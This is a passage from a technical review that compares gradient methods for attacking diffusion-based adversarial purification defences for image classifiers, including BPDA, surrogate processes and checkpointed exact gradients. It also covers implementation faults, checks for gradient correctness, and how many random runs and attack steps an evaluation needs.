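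Smaller steps would reduce the adjoint method's errors, but the method would then converge on the gradient of the ideal continuous process, which differs slightly from the gradient of the 100-step program that the user runs as the defence. Kang and colleagues point out that the method also doesn't apply to purifiers defined by discrete steps.

### The surrogate process

Lee and Kim proposed a purifier with fewer steps instead. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones, with roughly similar results. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, they raised the step size from 0.001 to 0.005, which cut the process from 100 steps to 20, few enough for ordinary backpropagation to fit in memory. For GDMP, they kept all four rounds of purification but used six denoising steps per round instead of 36.

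The attacker uses the short process both forwards and backwards to build the adversarial example, and the evaluator then tests the finished example on the real 100-step defence. BPDA, by contrast, runs the real purifier on every forward pass. A surrogate gradient is therefore the exact gradient of a different defence, and it is useful to the extent that the two defences respond to changes in the input in the same way. Lee and Kim suggest that using fewer steps may also reduce randomness in the gradient.

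Attacks on the same full-length DiffPure were much stronger when the surrogate had more steps. Accuracy under attack was 62.93% with a 4-step surrogate, 50.12% with 10 steps and 46.84% with 20. It was still falling at 20 steps, so a longer surrogate could probably reduce it further.

Memory use and running time both grow with the length of the surrogate. Even with a surrogate of 30 denoising steps, Lee and Kim needed almost ten days on one A100, a large data-centre GPU, for a single experiment of 200 PGD steps and 20 random runs per step.

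### DiffAttack's segment-wise method

Kang and colleagues returned to the real purifier and its actual steps. Their algorithm first runs the purifier and saves only the picture at each step. Then, one step at a time, it rebuilds the calculation, carries the gradient back through it, and frees the memory. In their memory tests on batches of 16 pictures, the earlier approach of keeping the whole calculation could not reach 30 steps. Their algorithm's memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps.

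DiffAttack also changes what the attacker maximises. Kang and colleagues worried that the classification gradient would vanish or explode on its way back through thousands of network layers, so they added a second loss that enters part-way through the purifier:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dev}}.$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second, the deviated-reconstruction loss, measures the distance between the image as noise is added and the image as noise is removed, at the same noise level. Increasing this distance makes the purifier reconstruct the wrong image. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. If it is too large, the attack puts too little emphasis on changing the classifier's decision.

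Du and colleagues dispute that this is an exact-gradient attack, and describe the segment-wise method as avoiding an explicit step-by-step chain rule. That description seems inconsistent with the published algorithm, which multiplies by each step's derivative in turn, much as their own does. Two other points support their objection better. First, adding a second loss means that the gradient, however accurate, no longer points towards the fastest rise in classification loss. Second, Du and colleagues report that DiffAttack still used the adjoint method for DiffPure itself, as do Kassis and colleagues.

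DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's reported accuracy from 70.64% under the adjoint attack to 46.88%. Some of that drop comes from the scoring. When Du and colleagues purified each finished example from DiffAttack's pipeline once more, the accuracy was 55.49%. Kassis and colleagues rebuilt DiffAttack with exact gradients and found that its extra loss added little. On CIFAR-10, the rebuilt attack left DiffPure with 39.45% accuracy under a majority vote, the same as the plain attack. On ImageNet, with the DeiT-S classifier, accuracy was 42.21%, compared with 32.81% under the plain attack.

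### Exact gradients by checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing is an older technique for training deep networks when memory is short. The program keeps a step's input, discards the intermediate results inside the step, and recomputes them from the input later.

Suppose a calculation has two steps, each of which adds 1 and then squares the result. Starting from 1, the first step adds 1 to get 2 and squares it to get 4. The second adds 1 to get 5 and squares it to get 25. Ordinary backpropagation stores the 2 and the 5, while checkpointing stores only the inputs to the two steps, 1 and 4. On the backward pass, checkpointing recomputes the 5 from the 4, finds the second step's derivative, 2 × 5 = 10, and discards the 5. It then recomputes the 2 from the 1 and finds the first step's derivative, 2 × 2 = 4. The product of the two, 40, is the exact derivative of the whole calculation.

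For a purifier, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run all $T$ steps forwards without recording the calculation. Save the picture at each step, together with the noise or the random seed that produced it.
2. Classify the purified picture and compute $g_0$ by ordinary backpropagation.
3. Load $x_1$ and its noise, and recompute $x_0$ from them, this time recording the calculation.
4. Multiply $x_0$ by $g_0$ pixel by pixel, add up the products while treating $g_0$ as a constant, and differentiate the sum with respect to $x_1$. The result is $J_1^{\top}g_0$, which is $g_1$.
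5. Discard the recorded calculation, load $x_2$, and repeat until $g_T$ is known.

With the sum in the fourth step, the program never has to write out the Jacobian, which has over nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 picture. The saved pictures take up very little memory. At four bytes per value, 100 of them need 1.2 megabytes, and the 1,500 from the energy-based purifier need 18 megabytes.

This procedure gives the exact gradient, apart from rounding, when the attacked picture enters the purifier only at the start. A guided purifier such as GDMP uses the attacked picture again at every step, so the program must also add the gradients from those extra paths. Checkpointing code is also prone to subtle errors, so an attack labelled "exact" may not compute exact gradients.

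An exact gradient can also be uninformative, even when the code is right. Du and colleagues found a neat case in the original energy-based purifier. Because its Langevin steps follow the gradient of the energy $U$, their Jacobian contains the second derivatives of $U$:

$$J=I-\frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla^2U.$$

The network that computes $U$ uses Leaky ReLU, whose graph is two straight lines. Its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, which makes every Jacobian the identity matrix. The exact gradient therefore equals the gradient from identity BPDA. Re-testing this purifier gave 53.5%, close to the original 54.90%. The result fell to 6.08% only after the energy network was retrained with a smooth function in place of Leaky ReLU. A better attack on the original purifier might run it forwards and take gradients from a smooth copy, which is the general form of BPDA.

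### What each method costs

Most of the differences in speed come from the number of network evaluations. The table lists this number for one run through a purifier of $T$ steps, with a surrogate of $S$ steps. It also gives the times per image that Du and colleagues measured for DiffPure, all on the same hardware.

| Method | Memory grows with | Forward evaluations | Backward evaluations | Minutes per image |
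|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity BPDA | nothing | $T$ | none | – |
| Adjoint method | nothing | $2T$ | $T$ | 23 |
| Surrogate process | $S$ | $S$ | $S$ | about 4 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | $T$ | $T$ | $T$ | – |
| Segment-wise or checkpointing | saved pictures only | $2T$ | $T$ | 18 |

The adjoint method is no faster than checkpointing because both re-evaluate the network at every step of the backward pass, though Du and colleagues concede that larger batches might make the adjoint method slightly faster. They found that checkpointing took roughly twice as long as ordinary backpropagation in a test on the energy-based purifier, with few enough steps for both methods to fit in memory.

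### DiffPure under four gradients

Three groups have attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with more than one kind of gradient. Scores can be compared within a column but not between columns, because the groups used different attack settings, images and scoring rules.

| Gradient | Lee and Kim | Kassis and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% | 72.27% | 86.08% |
| Adjoint | 74.38% | – | 91.67% |
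| Surrogate | 46.84% | 43.75% | 50.59% |
| Exact | – | 39.45% | 41.76% |

Lee and Kim used PGD with 20 random runs per step. Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack on 256 images and took a majority vote over ten purifications. Du and colleagues used PGD and averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications.

By far the largest drop is between the adjoint method and the surrogate, at 27.54 points for Lee and Kim and about 41 for Du and colleagues. The adjoint method keeps the purifier at full length but computes its derivatives incorrectly, whereas the surrogate correctly differentiates a drastically shortened purifier. Incorrect derivatives evidently weaken an attack much more than shortening the purifier does.

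Lee and Kim checked this on a variant of DiffPure that adds no noise during denoising and takes only ten steps, so that the exact gradient fitted in memory. Accuracy was 70.47% under the adjoint attack, 35.96% with the exact gradient and 36.41% with a four-step surrogate. This is the cleanest comparison because the defence stayed fixed and all three gradients were available, but the variant is an easier target than DiffPure itself.

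The adjoint figure from Du and colleagues needs some caution because the sample size in their table appears to be wrong. The table gives 100 pictures for that attack and 510 for the surrogate, but no whole number of pictures out of 100 gives 91.67%. A score of 55 out of 60 does, and the other adjoint figures in the table also fit a sample of 60. With either sample size, the attack had almost no effect, lowering accuracy only from 93.33% to 91.67%. It is unclear why the adjoint method did so much worse here than for Lee and Kim, though its dependence on the numerical solver may be part of the reason.

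The gap between the surrogate and the exact gradient is smaller and less certain. Kassis and colleagues found a 4.3-point difference, or 11 of 256 images, and say it proves the advantage of exact gradients "unequivocally". They don't report how many images each attack broke that the other missed. In an earlier comparison, scored on a single purification, robust accuracy was 48.05% under their exact attack and 48.28% in the published surrogate result, practically a tie.

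Du and colleagues found a gap of nearly nine points on 510 pictures, but their surrogate run seems to have changed the defence as well as the gradient. Accuracy on unattacked pictures was 87.06% instead of 93.33%, which they attribute to the surrogate's denoising steps. That suggests they scored the shortened purifier, whereas Lee and Kim's procedure calls for scoring the full one. Both comparisons favour the exact gradient, which probably has a modest advantage, but neither establishes how large it is.

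### Is a good approximation enough?

The main argument for the surrogate is that it is faster, taking about 4 minutes per image compared with 18 for the exact gradient. Du and colleagues took nine days to run a complete experiment on DiffPure with exact gradients, and at the same ratio a surrogate would have taken two. An evaluator could use the time saved for more attack steps, more random runs or more images. Testing 4.5 times as many images would roughly halve the sampling error.

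Kassis and colleagues reply that memory is the bottleneck for these defences, and that the surrogate doesn't relieve it. A ten-step surrogate still has to hold the calculations for all ten steps in memory at once, while checkpointing holds one step at a time. They add that real attackers prepare their adversarial examples in advance, so saving time brings them no practical benefit.

This argument is convincing about attackers but less so about evaluators, who have deadlines and limited budgets. The point about memory is stronger than it looks, because spare memory can be used to save time. Kassis and colleagues used it to purify many copies of a picture in parallel. On one A100, an exact gradient took about 17 seconds whether they averaged over one run or ten. Averaging over 128 runs took about 53 seconds, compared with over 36 minutes if they had done the runs one after another. The benefit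 is smaller on ImageNet, where one run took about 16 seconds and eight in parallel took 75.

Testing on more images also can't make up for a weak gradient. It narrows the uncertainty around the surrogate attack's score, but it doesn't correct a score that is, say, five points too high.

### When each choice is defensible

A successful attack shows that a defence is broken whether the attack used exact or approximate gradients, so an attack with BPDA that brings accuracy close to zero doesn't need to be confirmed with exact gradients. The choice matters when an attack fails and someone wants to cite the failure as evidence of robustness.

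For that purpose, the exact gradient should be the default for any purifier whose steps all have useful derivatives. In 2023, Lee and Kim ranked direct backpropagation through the full defence first, the surrogate second as a fallback when memory ran out, and the adjoint method last. Checkpointing has since made the fallback mostly unnecessary.

BPDA is still the right choice for operations that have no useful derivative, such as rounding or thresholds. It can approximate the gradient of that one operation while the rest of the gradient is computed exactly. It is also worth running as a second attack on a defence with a jagged loss or piecewise-linear parts, preferably with a smooth approximation of the purifier instead of the identity. Identity BPDA alone provides little evidence about the robustness of a diffusion purifier.

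The surrogate is reasonable for tuning an attack, screening many versions of a defence, or making a first estimate on a large set of pictures. Anyone who publishes a surrogate score should give the number of steps and show how the score changes as that number increases. If the score is still falling at the longest surrogate that fits in memory, as it was for Lee and Kim, the attack has room to improve. Running the exact gradient on a subset of the same pictures would then show roughly how much.

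The segment-wise method with only the classification loss is equivalent to checkpointing, and is just as sound. Adding the extra loss makes it a different attack, which can be run alongside the one that uses only the classification loss but shouldn't replace it.

There is now little reason to use the adjoint method against these defences. It was slower than the exact gradient in the one direct timing, and attacks using it left the defences with far higher accuracy in every comparison. It was a sensible choice in 2022, when the alternative was to ignore the purifier's derivatives altogether.

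## Checking that a computed gradient is correct

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if every recomputed purification step is identical to the original and the gradient computation includes every path from the input to the loss. A mistake rarely produces an error message, so the attack still runs but succeeds on fewer images than it should.

Kassis and colleagues looked for such mistakes in attacks on diffusion purifiers, and report problems in every earlier implementation of checkpointing. They call their corrected version DiffGrad. To measure the damage, they took a CIFAR-10 picture, computed the gradient correctly ($g$) and with a fault ($g_{\text{wrong}}$), and reported the relative error:

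$$\frac{\lVert g-g_{\text{wrong}}\rVert_2}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

Relative error is less suited to PGD than it seems, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the correct gradient is (0.1, −0.5). If the program returns (0.2, −1.0), the relative error is 100%, but PGD takes exactly the same step. If it returns (−0.1, −0.5), the relative error is only 39%, but PGD moves one of the two pixels the wrong way. An evaluator would learn more from the share of entries with the right sign, which the measurements don't include.

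### Time steps that don't match

A denoising network takes two inputs, a noisy picture and a time that indicates the expected noise level. The usual library for running the denoising process, torchsde, converts the starting time into a tensor, PyTorch's number format, and counts down from there. Checkpointing code that keeps the time as an ordinary number and counts down separately will round differently, so the two passes call the network at slightly different times.

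Kassis and colleagues measured this fault at noise levels $t^*$ from 0.005 to 0.1. The relative error passed 90% at 0.03 and reached about 100% at 0.1, DiffPure's usual setting on CIFAR-10. Errors this large are far too big to dismiss as rounding noise. But they don't by themselves show that the faulty gradient is nearly at right angles to the correct one, as the paper concludes. Two gradients of equal length at right angles would give 141%, and a gradient that had shrunk almost to nothing without changing direction would give 100%.

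According to Kassis and colleagues, such tiny discrepancies do so much harm because they accumulate over many steps. Another possible cause is code that rounds the time down to a whole step number. In double-precision arithmetic, for instance, 0.3 − 0.1 is 0.19999999999999998. Multiplying by 10 and rounding down then gives step 1 instead of step 2.

The repair is simple, at least: use the same time values, in the same number format, in both passes.

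### Noise and GPU arithmetic

The backward pass should also reuse the noise from the forward pass. This matters little for DiffPure if the program restarts every step from a saved picture, because each step only adds its noise to the result, and this doesn't affect the derivative. For example, the slope of $3x^2+\epsilon$ at $x=2$ is 12 whatever the value of $\epsilon$. But if the program saved only every tenth picture, fresh noise would change the nine pictures in between, and the program would take derivatives at the wrong points.

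Using the wrong noise also matters when noise enters a step in some other way, as it can in a guided purifier. For example, the slope of $\epsilon x^2$ at $x=2$ is 2 if $\epsilon$ is 0.5, and −2 if $\epsilon$ is −0.5. Kassis and colleagues don't report a separate measurement for this fault. DiffGrad avoids it by saving a random seed on the forward pass and using it to regenerate the same noise on the backward pass.

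The smallest fault comes from the GPU. Nvidia's cuDNN library has several methods for computing a convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, and may pick a different one when the program repeats a step. Different methods add the same numbers in different orders, which affects the rounding. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the program subtracts one large number from the other first.

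For DiffPure, this produced a relative error of about 0.007%. Forcing cuDNN to use the same method every time reduced the error to exactly zero. An error this small can flip the signs only of gradient entries that were already close to zero, so it probably changes few attacks. Removing it is useful mainly because any remaining discrepancy must then come from a real mistake.

### Missing gradients through guidance

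A guided purifier such as GDMP uses the attacked picture $x$ at every step, to pull the result back towards it. A step therefore has the form $x_{t-1}=D_t(x_t,x,\epsilon_t)$, and $x$ reaches the loss directly through each of the $T$ steps as well as through the chain of pictures. Let $J_t$ and $g_t$ be the Jacobians and gradients along the chain, as before, and let $K_t$ hold the derivatives of the step's output with respect to $x$ itself. The exact gradient is

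$$\nabla_xL=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,g_T+\sum_{t=1}^{T}K_t^{\top}g_{t-1}.$$

Basic checkpointing computes only the first term. The pull is also usually the gradient of a distance between $x_t$ and $x$, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which automatic differentiation software leaves out by default. The program then treats the pull as a constant and computes $J_t$ incorrectly as well.

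Take a single pixel and two steps, and leave out the initial scaling. The denoiser halves the pixel value, and the guidance subtracts $0.2(x_t-x)$. Each step is then

$$x_{t-1}=0.5x_t-0.2(x_t-x)=0.3x_t+0.2x,$$

and two steps give $x_0=0.09x_2+0.26x$. Since $x_2$ is $x$ plus noise, the true slope is 0.35. A program that follows only the chain gets 0.09, and one that treats the pull as a constant gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. All three slopes have the same sign here, but in a purifier with thousands of pixels the missing terms can change signs too.

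Kassis and colleagues found that for GDMP the error in the incomplete gradient grew steeply with the number of steps. At 36 steps, which is one GDMP round, the error was more than 10,000 times the length of the correct gradient. The incomplete gradient must therefore have been far larger than the correct one, and the missing terms would have cancelled nearly all of it. They call the incomplete gradient "essentially meaningless" for an attack.

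The attack scores suggest that omitting the guidance terms weakens an attack only fairly modestly. Reportedly, no attack before DiffGrad included them, yet Lee and Kim's surrogate attack lowered GDMP's accuracy from 89.96% to 24.53%. DiffGrad, which includes them, lowered it to 19.53%. The surrogate used only six denoising steps per round, which may have kept the gradient error small.

The omission did far more damage in the case of MimicDiffusion. This purifier starts from pure noise and uses the attacked picture only as a guide, so the first term of the formula is zero and the guidance terms make up the whole gradient. An attack without them has nothing to follow. Kassis and colleagues restored the terms and ran AutoAttack, averaging over 128 random runs:

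| Classifier | Originally reported | Majority vote of 128 | Worst of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 92.67% | 25.78% | 2.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 92.26% | 27.73% | 4.3% |

The last column counts a picture as broken if any one of 128 purifications leads to a wrong label. This test is much stricter than the original, so the scoring accounts for some of the fall to 2.73%. A majority vote usually gives a defence a higher score than a single purification does, so the fall from 92.67% to 25.78% is better evidence that the original attack was flawed.

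### DiffHammer's fine and coarse steps

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) proposed *DiffHammer*, an attack on purifiers whose random runs produce gradients that point in conflicting directions. The attack is designed to estimate which runs share a weakness and give their gradients more weight. It is also designed to save time by combining the classifier's gradients from ten runs and backpropagating the result through only one of them.

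Kassis and colleagues found a separate problem when they read DiffHammer's public code in May 2025. DiffHammer takes its gradients from the surrogate process, which should use the same coarse steps forwards and backwards. The code instead ran the purifier forwards in steps of 0.01, saved the intermediate images, and went back through them in steps of 0.02. It therefore computed the derivative of each large step at an image produced by small steps, so the result is not the gradient of either the fine-step or the coarse-step process.

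At these settings, the relative error averaged about 100% over ten repeats. This error is relative to a correctly computed surrogate gradient, so it shows that the code departs from Lee and Kim's method, but not how far its gradient is from the defence's exact gradient. Using one step size throughout, or computing the exact gradient, would fix the code.

Kassis and colleagues then rebuilt three attacks on DiffPure with DiffGrad. The scores count a picture as broken if any of ten purifications fails:

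| Attack | Wang, Fu and colleagues | Kassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.05% | 17.19% |
| DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% |
| DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% |

(Kassis and colleagues quote the first figure as 36.91%, but that is the original paper's result for GDMP. They seem to have swapped the two.)

Every score fell by more than 12 points, but correcting the gradient was not the only change. The standard attack was PGD in the first column and AutoAttack in the second, and the two columns used different images. The step size of 0.01 also implies that the purifier took ten steps, whereas DiffPure normally takes 100.

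Wang, Fu and colleagues argued from their results that averaging gradients over all runs is a poor strategy. Kassis and colleagues reply that the standard attack looked weak only because its gradients were wrong. The table supports this reply only in part. DiffHammer's lead over the standard attack fell only from about eight points to seven after the correction. Under a majority vote, however, its lead on DiffPure shrank to three pictures out of 256, and on GDMP the standard attack did clearly better, reducing accuracy to 16.8%, compared with 25.39% under DiffHammer.

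### Can a faulty exact gradient be worse than an approximation?

A comparison of attacks on DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with a single purification scored, seems to settle this question. Kassis and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 62.11% under the "full" gradient from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Accuracy was 48.05% under Kassis and colleagues' own corrected gradient and 48.28% under Lee and Kim's surrogate. On these figures, the surrogate, which only approximates the gradient, lowered accuracy by almost 14 points more than the "full" gradient, which was meant to be exact.

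However, the 62.11% needs checking. Liu and colleagues report that number for a version of DiffPure whose diffusion model they had retrained to resist attacks. Under the same attack, which used 20 PGD steps with ten random runs each, ordinary DiffPure scored 55.96%. It scored 48.93% under a longer attack with 200 steps and 20 runs. Kassis and colleagues may have meant a different result with the same value. If they took the number from the wrong column, the gap to their own 48.05% shrinks to about eight points, or to less than one point under the longer attack.

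A second comparison matches the settings more closely. Kassis and colleagues repeated an evaluation by Liu and colleagues with 20 attack steps and ten random runs, counting a picture as broken if any of 20 final purifications failed. They report that DiffPure's accuracy fell from 56.25% to 30.86%. This is stronger evidence of a faulty gradient, but they infer the fault from the score and don't say what mistake the earlier code contained.

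*ADBM* (2024), which proposes another diffusion purifier, likewise judged the existing attacks on DiffPure insufficient, including an earlier one that used checkpointing. Liu and colleagues instead attribute DiffPure's resistance to its randomness, which they say keeps the attacker from finding the most effective direction. Randomness and a faulty gradient both raise the score, so an evaluator can't tell from the score alone which is responsible. The direct measurements of gradient error are better evidence that a nominally exact gradient can be worse than a sound approximation.

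### When the exact gradient is uninformative

A correctly computed gradient can still be useless, as with the energy-based purifier of Hill and colleagues. Each of its Langevin steps has the Jacobian $J_k=I-\frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla^2U(X_k)$, where $\nabla^2U$ is the Hessian of the energy (its matrix of second derivatives). The network's activation function makes the Hessian zero almost everywhere, so $J_k=I$ there.

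The energy network consists of linear operations and Leaky ReLU, a function $\varphi$ that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.05. With one layer of this kind, the energy and its gradient are

$$U(x)=w^{\top}\varphi(Ax+b),\qquad \nabla U(x)=A^{\top}S\,w.$$

Here $S$ is a diagonal matrix with an entry of 1 for each positive component of $Ax+b$ and 0.05 for each negative one. A small enough change in $x$ doesn't change any of these signs, so $S$ and $\nabla U$ stay constant and the Hessian is zero. This fails only where a component is exactly zero, which practically never happens with a noisy picture. The same argument holds with more layers.

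Every $J_k$ is therefore the identity matrix, which is why the exact gradient coincides with that of identity BPDA.

The purifier doesn't behave like the identity over larger distances, though. Let the energy of a single pixel be $\varphi(x)$, set $\tau^2/2$ to 0.1 and ignore the noise, so that a step subtracts 0.1 times the slope. At an input of 0.04 the slope is 1, so the output is 0.04 − 0.1 = −0.06. At an input of −0.04 the slope is 0.05, so the output is −0.04 − 0.005 = −0.045. Lowering the input by 0.08 therefore raises the output by 0.015, although the exact derivative is 1 at both points, which implies a fall of 0.08.

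Du and colleagues therefore trained a new energy model with a smooth activation function,

$$(1-a)x+a\sqrt{x^2+e^2}-ae,\qquad a=0.49,\; e=0.01.$$

Its slope rises continuously from 0.02 to 1, mostly within a narrow band around zero, and its second derivative at zero is 49. In the one-pixel example, the Jacobian at zero becomes 1 − 0.1 × 49 = −3.9, so the gradient now includes the effect of the bend.

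The zero Hessian is a more convincing explanation for the improvement than their second one, that repeated multiplication by Leaky ReLU's slope of 0.05 makes gradients vanish in deep networks. Vanishing gradients can't account for the improvement, because the smooth function has an even smaller slope, 0.02, for strongly negative inputs.

Du and colleagues present 6.08% as an evaluation of the defence by Hill and colleagues, but the figure comes from a smooth model with a different activation function and different trained weights. Under BPDA with an adaptive step size, a weak attack, the original scored 53.5% and the smooth model 55.10%. These similar scores suggest that the two models behave alike, but don't show that they fail on the same pictures.

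A transfer test would help close this gap. An evaluator would run the adversarial examples made for the smooth model through the original purifier and classifier, and count how many still succeed. If accuracy fell to, say, 10%, the original defence would be broken within its own threat model, and its 53.5% would have been a result of gradient masking. If accuracy stayed near 53.5%, the test would not settle the question, since the examples might depend on peculiarities of the smooth model's weights. Du and colleagues report no such test.

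A smooth copy with the original weights would be a closer stand-in. Setting $a$ to 0.475 would reproduce Leaky ReLU's two slopes, 0.05 and 1. The attacker could start with a large $e$ to smooth out the bends, then reduce it during the attack.

Ordinary diffusion purifiers avoid this problem because each step uses the network's output rather than the gradient of that output, so the Jacobian contains first derivatives. Du and colleagues also note that the activation function in their diffusion models is smooth.

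MimicDiffusion is more puzzling. It measures closeness to the guide by summing absolute differences. The gradient of that sum consists of signs, and the derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere. If the attacked picture influenced the purifier only through this gradient, the exact gradient for the attack would be zero too. The fall to 25.78% shows that the attack still found useful directions, perhaps through some other part of the implementation or through AutoAttack's black-box component.

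### A test routine

Most of these faults are cheap to detect before a long attack begins. The following checks run from the simplest to the most demanding.

1. **Fix everything random.** Set the seeds, store or regenerate the noise, and make cuDNN deterministic. Two runs on the same picture should then give identical outputs and identical gradients.
2. **Match the states.** During the backward pass, compare every recomputed picture with the one saved on the forward pass. Kassis and colleagues required an exact match at every time step, and have published their code.
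3. **Compare with ordinary backpropagation.** Shorten the purifier until the whole calculation fits in memory, then compute the gradient both ways. Du and colleagues found agreement to between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$. For their energy model, memory limits this check to about 150 of the 1,500 steps.
4. **Use finite differences at full length.** Choose a direction $v$ and a small distance $h$, run the purifier and classifier at $x+hv$ and $x-hv$ with the same noise, and check that

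$$\frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2h}\approx v^{\top}g.$$

For the function that squares a number twice, the exact derivative at 3 is 108. With $h=0.01$, the formula gives (82.0854 − 79.9254)/0.02, or about 108.00. The noise has to be the same in both runs, because if fresh noise changed the loss by 0.1, dividing by 0.02 would introduce an error of 5.

Double precision helps because rounding errors can otherwise hide a small difference in loss. The evaluator should test several random directions as well as the sign of the gradient, which is the direction in which PGD steps. Each direction needs two forward runs. Kassis and colleagues report that one DiffPure purification takes roughly five seconds on a large GPU, so ten directions would take under two minutes, though double precision would be slower.

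No single check catches every fault:

| Fault | Matching states | Short chain | Finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times rounded differently | yes | weakly, as the error grows with length | yes |
| Noise not replayed | yes | only if it affects the gradient | only if it affects the gradient |
| Nondeterministic GPU methods | yes | barely | no |
| Missing guidance terms | no | only if the reference includes them | yes |
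| Mixed fine and coarse steps | yes | yes | yes |
| Hessian zero almost everywhere | no | no | only with larger steps |

The fourth row matters for DiffGrad itself. Kassis and colleagues derive the guidance terms mathematically and say that matching the states also confirms them. But a program that left those terms out would still recompute every picture perfectly, because the omission affects only the derivatives. Finite differences would test the terms directly. In the two-step guidance example, they would give 0.35, showing that the program that returned 0.09 was wrong.

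For a defence with a zero Hessian, a finite-difference check with a small $h$ will pass even though the gradient is useless to the attack, because the gradient is still correct. Repeating the check with $h$ as large as a PGD step shows whether the gradient still predicts the change in loss over the distances the attack will cover.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests a final check on the whole attack. They gave the attacker the exact noise the purifier would use, which makes the defence deterministic for the attacker. A purifier with noise only in its first stage lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. A purifier with noise in both stages kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew the noise in both.

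To check whether randomness is making an attack fail, an evaluator can use one fixed draw of noise for both the attack and the scoring. The resulting accuracy is a poor measure of robustness, since real attackers rarely know the noise. But if accuracy stays high, randomness can't be the reason, and the evaluator should suspect that the gradient is wrong.

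## Setting the attack's steps, samples and loss

An attack with a correct gradient can still fail if it averages too few random runs, stops too soon or maximises the wrong loss. Adding runs and steps takes a lot of compute. *ADBM* attacks DiffPure with 200 PGD steps and 20 random runs per step. With 100 denoising steps in each run, attacking one image takes 400,000 calls to the denoising network, not counting the backward passes.

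### How many random runs to average

If the gradients from single runs of a random purifier have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the average of $N$ independent runs has

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar g_N)=\frac{\Sigma}{N}.$$

The variance falls as $1/N$, so the typical error falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and halving it takes four times as many runs. PGD's sign step uses only the sign of each pixel's averaged gradient. The chance that this sign is correct depends on the size of the pixel's true average gradient relative to the gradient's standard deviation from run to run. The table gives that chance, treating the average over $N$ runs as normally distributed.

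| Mean ÷ standard deviation | 1 run | 10 runs | 20 runs | 64 runs | 128 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 62% | 67% | 79% | 87% |
| 0.02 | 51% | 53% | 54% | 56% | 59% |

Ten runs are plenty for a pixel in the first row, but for a pixel in the last row, even 128 runs give the correct sign only slightly more than half the time.

Kassis and colleagues measured the noise in the averaged gradient for one CIFAR-10 image defended by DiffPure. For each number of runs $N$, they computed the averaged gradient 20 times, measured the distance from each result to the one farthest from it, and averaged those distances. The average distance fell steeply at first and kept falling until about 64 runs, after which they describe it as level. Most earlier studies had used 10 to 20 runs.

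The curve probably levels off less than it appears to. By the square-root rule, going from 64 to 128 runs should still cut the distance by 29%, but that change is hard to see on a graph that starts at one or a few runs. The measurement also covers only one picture and uses the length of the error instead of the share of wrong signs. It is good evidence that ten runs leave a lot of noise, but weak evidence that 64 is a threshold.

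A cleaner gradient doesn't necessarily make an attack stronger. When *ADBM* raised the number of runs per step from 20 to 40, DiffPure's robust accuracy went from 45.83% to 45.64%, a difference well within the noise. Kassis and colleagues raised the number from 10 to 128 and also made the scoring stricter, counting a picture as broken if any of 128 purifications failed instead of any of 10. Both changes should have lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy, but it rose from 17.19% to 17.58%, a difference of one picture out of 256. GDMP's robust accuracy fell from 7.03% to 5.47%.

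Kassis and colleagues recommend 10 runs as a practical default on CIFAR-10, and 64 to 128 for testing a new attack method. On ImageNet they recommend 8, the most that fitted on their 40 GB GPU at once. They say that more runs, split into batches, brought negligible gains on both datasets.

### How many steps to take

More steps can partly make up for fewer runs per step, because PGD adds up its moves and some of the errors cancel. Suppose a pixel's mean gradient is a small fraction $r$ of its standard deviation, and the attack takes $K$ steps with $N$ runs each. The net number of steps in the right direction is then about $0.8\,rK\sqrt N$, while random scatter is about $\sqrt K$. The ratio of the two is

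$$0.8\,r\sqrt{KN},$$

which depends only on the total number of runs, $KN$. To a first approximation, 200 steps with 20 runs each are therefore as good as 4,000 steps with one run each.

The trade stops working when the pixel reaches the edge of its permitted interval. *ADBM* uses a step size of 0.007 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and at a limit of 8/255 the interval is only nine steps wide. A pixel whose sign is correct 54% of the time moves back and forth across the interval, and after a few dozen steps its position no longer depends on where it started. It is then about four times as likely to be at the correct edge as at the wrong one, however many more steps the attack takes. Halving the step size would raise that ratio to about 18. Adding steps at a fixed size therefore does little to counter noise, and an evaluator who doubles the number of steps should also try a smaller size.

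This may be partly why *ADBM* gained nothing from doubling the steps. DiffPure scored 46.16% after 400 steps and 45.83% after 200. Each figure is a mean of three attacks on 512 pictures, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the test rules out a large gain but could easily miss a one-point gain.

Attacks with much smaller budgets are clearly weaker. The short attack by Liu and colleagues left DiffPure about seven points more accurate than their long one did. *ADBM* also quotes a figure of 53.52% from an attack by Chen and colleagues (2023) that used exact gradients but, according to *ADBM*, too few steps or runs. It cites Gao and colleagues (2022) on the need for enough of both when testing random preprocessing.

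### PGD or AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the standard attack for testing adversarially trained networks, and many authors have also used it on purifiers. Its version for random defences averages over 20 runs. Lee and Kim compared it with PGD+EOT on CIFAR-10, using 200 PGD steps and 20 runs per step, and *ADBM* repeated the comparison with exact gradients.

| Defence and limit | Comparison by | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
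|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Lee and Kim | 46.84% | 63.60% |
| ADP, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Lee and Kim | 33.48% | 59.53% |
| DiffPure, ℓ2 0.5 | Lee and Kim | 79.45% | 81.70% |
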